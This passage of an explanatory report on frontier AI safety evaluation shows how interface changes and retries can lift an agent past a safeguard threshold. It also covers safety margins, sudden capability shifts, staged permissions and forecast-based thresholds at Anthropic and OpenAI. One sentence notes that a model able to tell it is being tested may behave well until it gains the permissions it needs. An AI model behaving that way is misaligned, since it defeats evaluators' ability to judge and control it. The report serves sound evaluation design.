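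The drawback here is the number of systems to test. With four run-time budgets, six sets of data and eight sets of permissions, one model has 192 possible configurations. At a week per test, testing them all would take almost four years. The developer may also never learn that a customer has added a tool, so the customer would have to share the duty to test, and may lack the skill or the means.

The choice therefore depends mostly on who controls the interface. If a misuser could choose the interface, the developer has to test the model with the strongest one it can build. If the developer controls it, as with agents that work inside the company, testing the actual system is more accurate and shows which permissions matter. Careless testing of either kind can miss capabilities. In Anthropic's robotics study, a test of whether a language model could drive a robot's joints directly would have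 missed what the same model could do by supervising a trained controller.

### A model that passes its test

An interface upgrade can move a model past a threshold, as in this hypothetical example. A safety policy requires stronger safeguards once an agent completes half of a set of hard computer tasks. The developer adds a margin of 10 percentage points, so it applies the safeguards at 40%. Each task has 20 steps, and one mistake fails the task. In the evaluation, the agent works from plain screenshots and has one attempt per task. It gets 95% of steps right, so it completes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the tasks. Because this is below 40%, the developer releases the agent without the stronger safeguards.

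A customer then replaces the screenshots with a structured text description of the screen, which raises the agent's accuracy per step from 95% to 98%. The customer also allows three attempts and has a program that recognizes success:

| Tasks completed | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain screenshots | 36% | 74% |
| Structured text | 67% | 96% |

Either change alone takes the system well past the threshold, while the model's parameters, training compute and perplexity stay the same. The 10-point margin protected against small errors in measuring the original system, but not against changes to the system itself.

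These figures assume that mistakes are independent. If the agent fails some tasks every time because it lacks a particular skill, extra attempts will help less. But the size of the change is realistic. In RoboTeam, sharper images doubled the number of tasks the same model completed.

The developer could have avoided the mistake in two ways. It could have tested the model with structured text and several attempts, both of which a customer could easily provide. Or it could have approved only the configuration it tested and required a new evaluation before anybody changed the observations or the number of attempts. The second option needs enforcement, such as a limit on repeated requests for the same task.

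### Safety margins and sudden changes

To set a safety margin, a developer has to predict how much a system will improve before the next test. Early versions of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If a test score rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold increase adds about 8 points, so a developer with a threshold of 50% would need to act at 42%.

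Anthropic found that it could not calculate such a buffer with confidence. In October 2024, it acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin and it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk small because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need proper predictions later. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment under existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which leaves the distance to judgement.

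Some sudden changes are partly a product of the test. In the 20-step tasks, steady progress on single steps looks abrupt in the overall score:

| Steps done correctly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Tracking only completed tasks gives an evaluator little warning at first, because raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% adds just 11 points to the overall score. Recording individual steps lets the evaluator see the trend and predict roughly when the overall score will climb. For long tasks, the margin should therefore apply to the success rate per step as well as to the final result.

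Other changes may give no such warning. In the 2022 traffic experiment, larger networks switched from merging to blocking the ramp, and no one has identified a measurement of the smaller networks that would have predicted it. A bigger margin on the same score wouldn't have helped, because you can't tell from a merging network's score how close it is to the switch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists as a limitation of its argument about misalignment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

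Developers can limit how much harm a sudden change could do. They can first run a new model with few permissions and a short run-time budget, then expand one of these at a time and test after each change. Permissions suit this approach because developers can withdraw them quickly, whereas they can't easily remove an ability that training has produced. Expanding several at once is riskier because the axes can interact. This approach causes delays, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well until it has the permissions it needs.

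Developers can also act before a test gives a clear answer. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Anthropic's research threshold likewise applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic decided in November that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, although a day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both judgments can be true because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

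Thresholds that rely on expectations can give earlier warning, but they are harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain about it.
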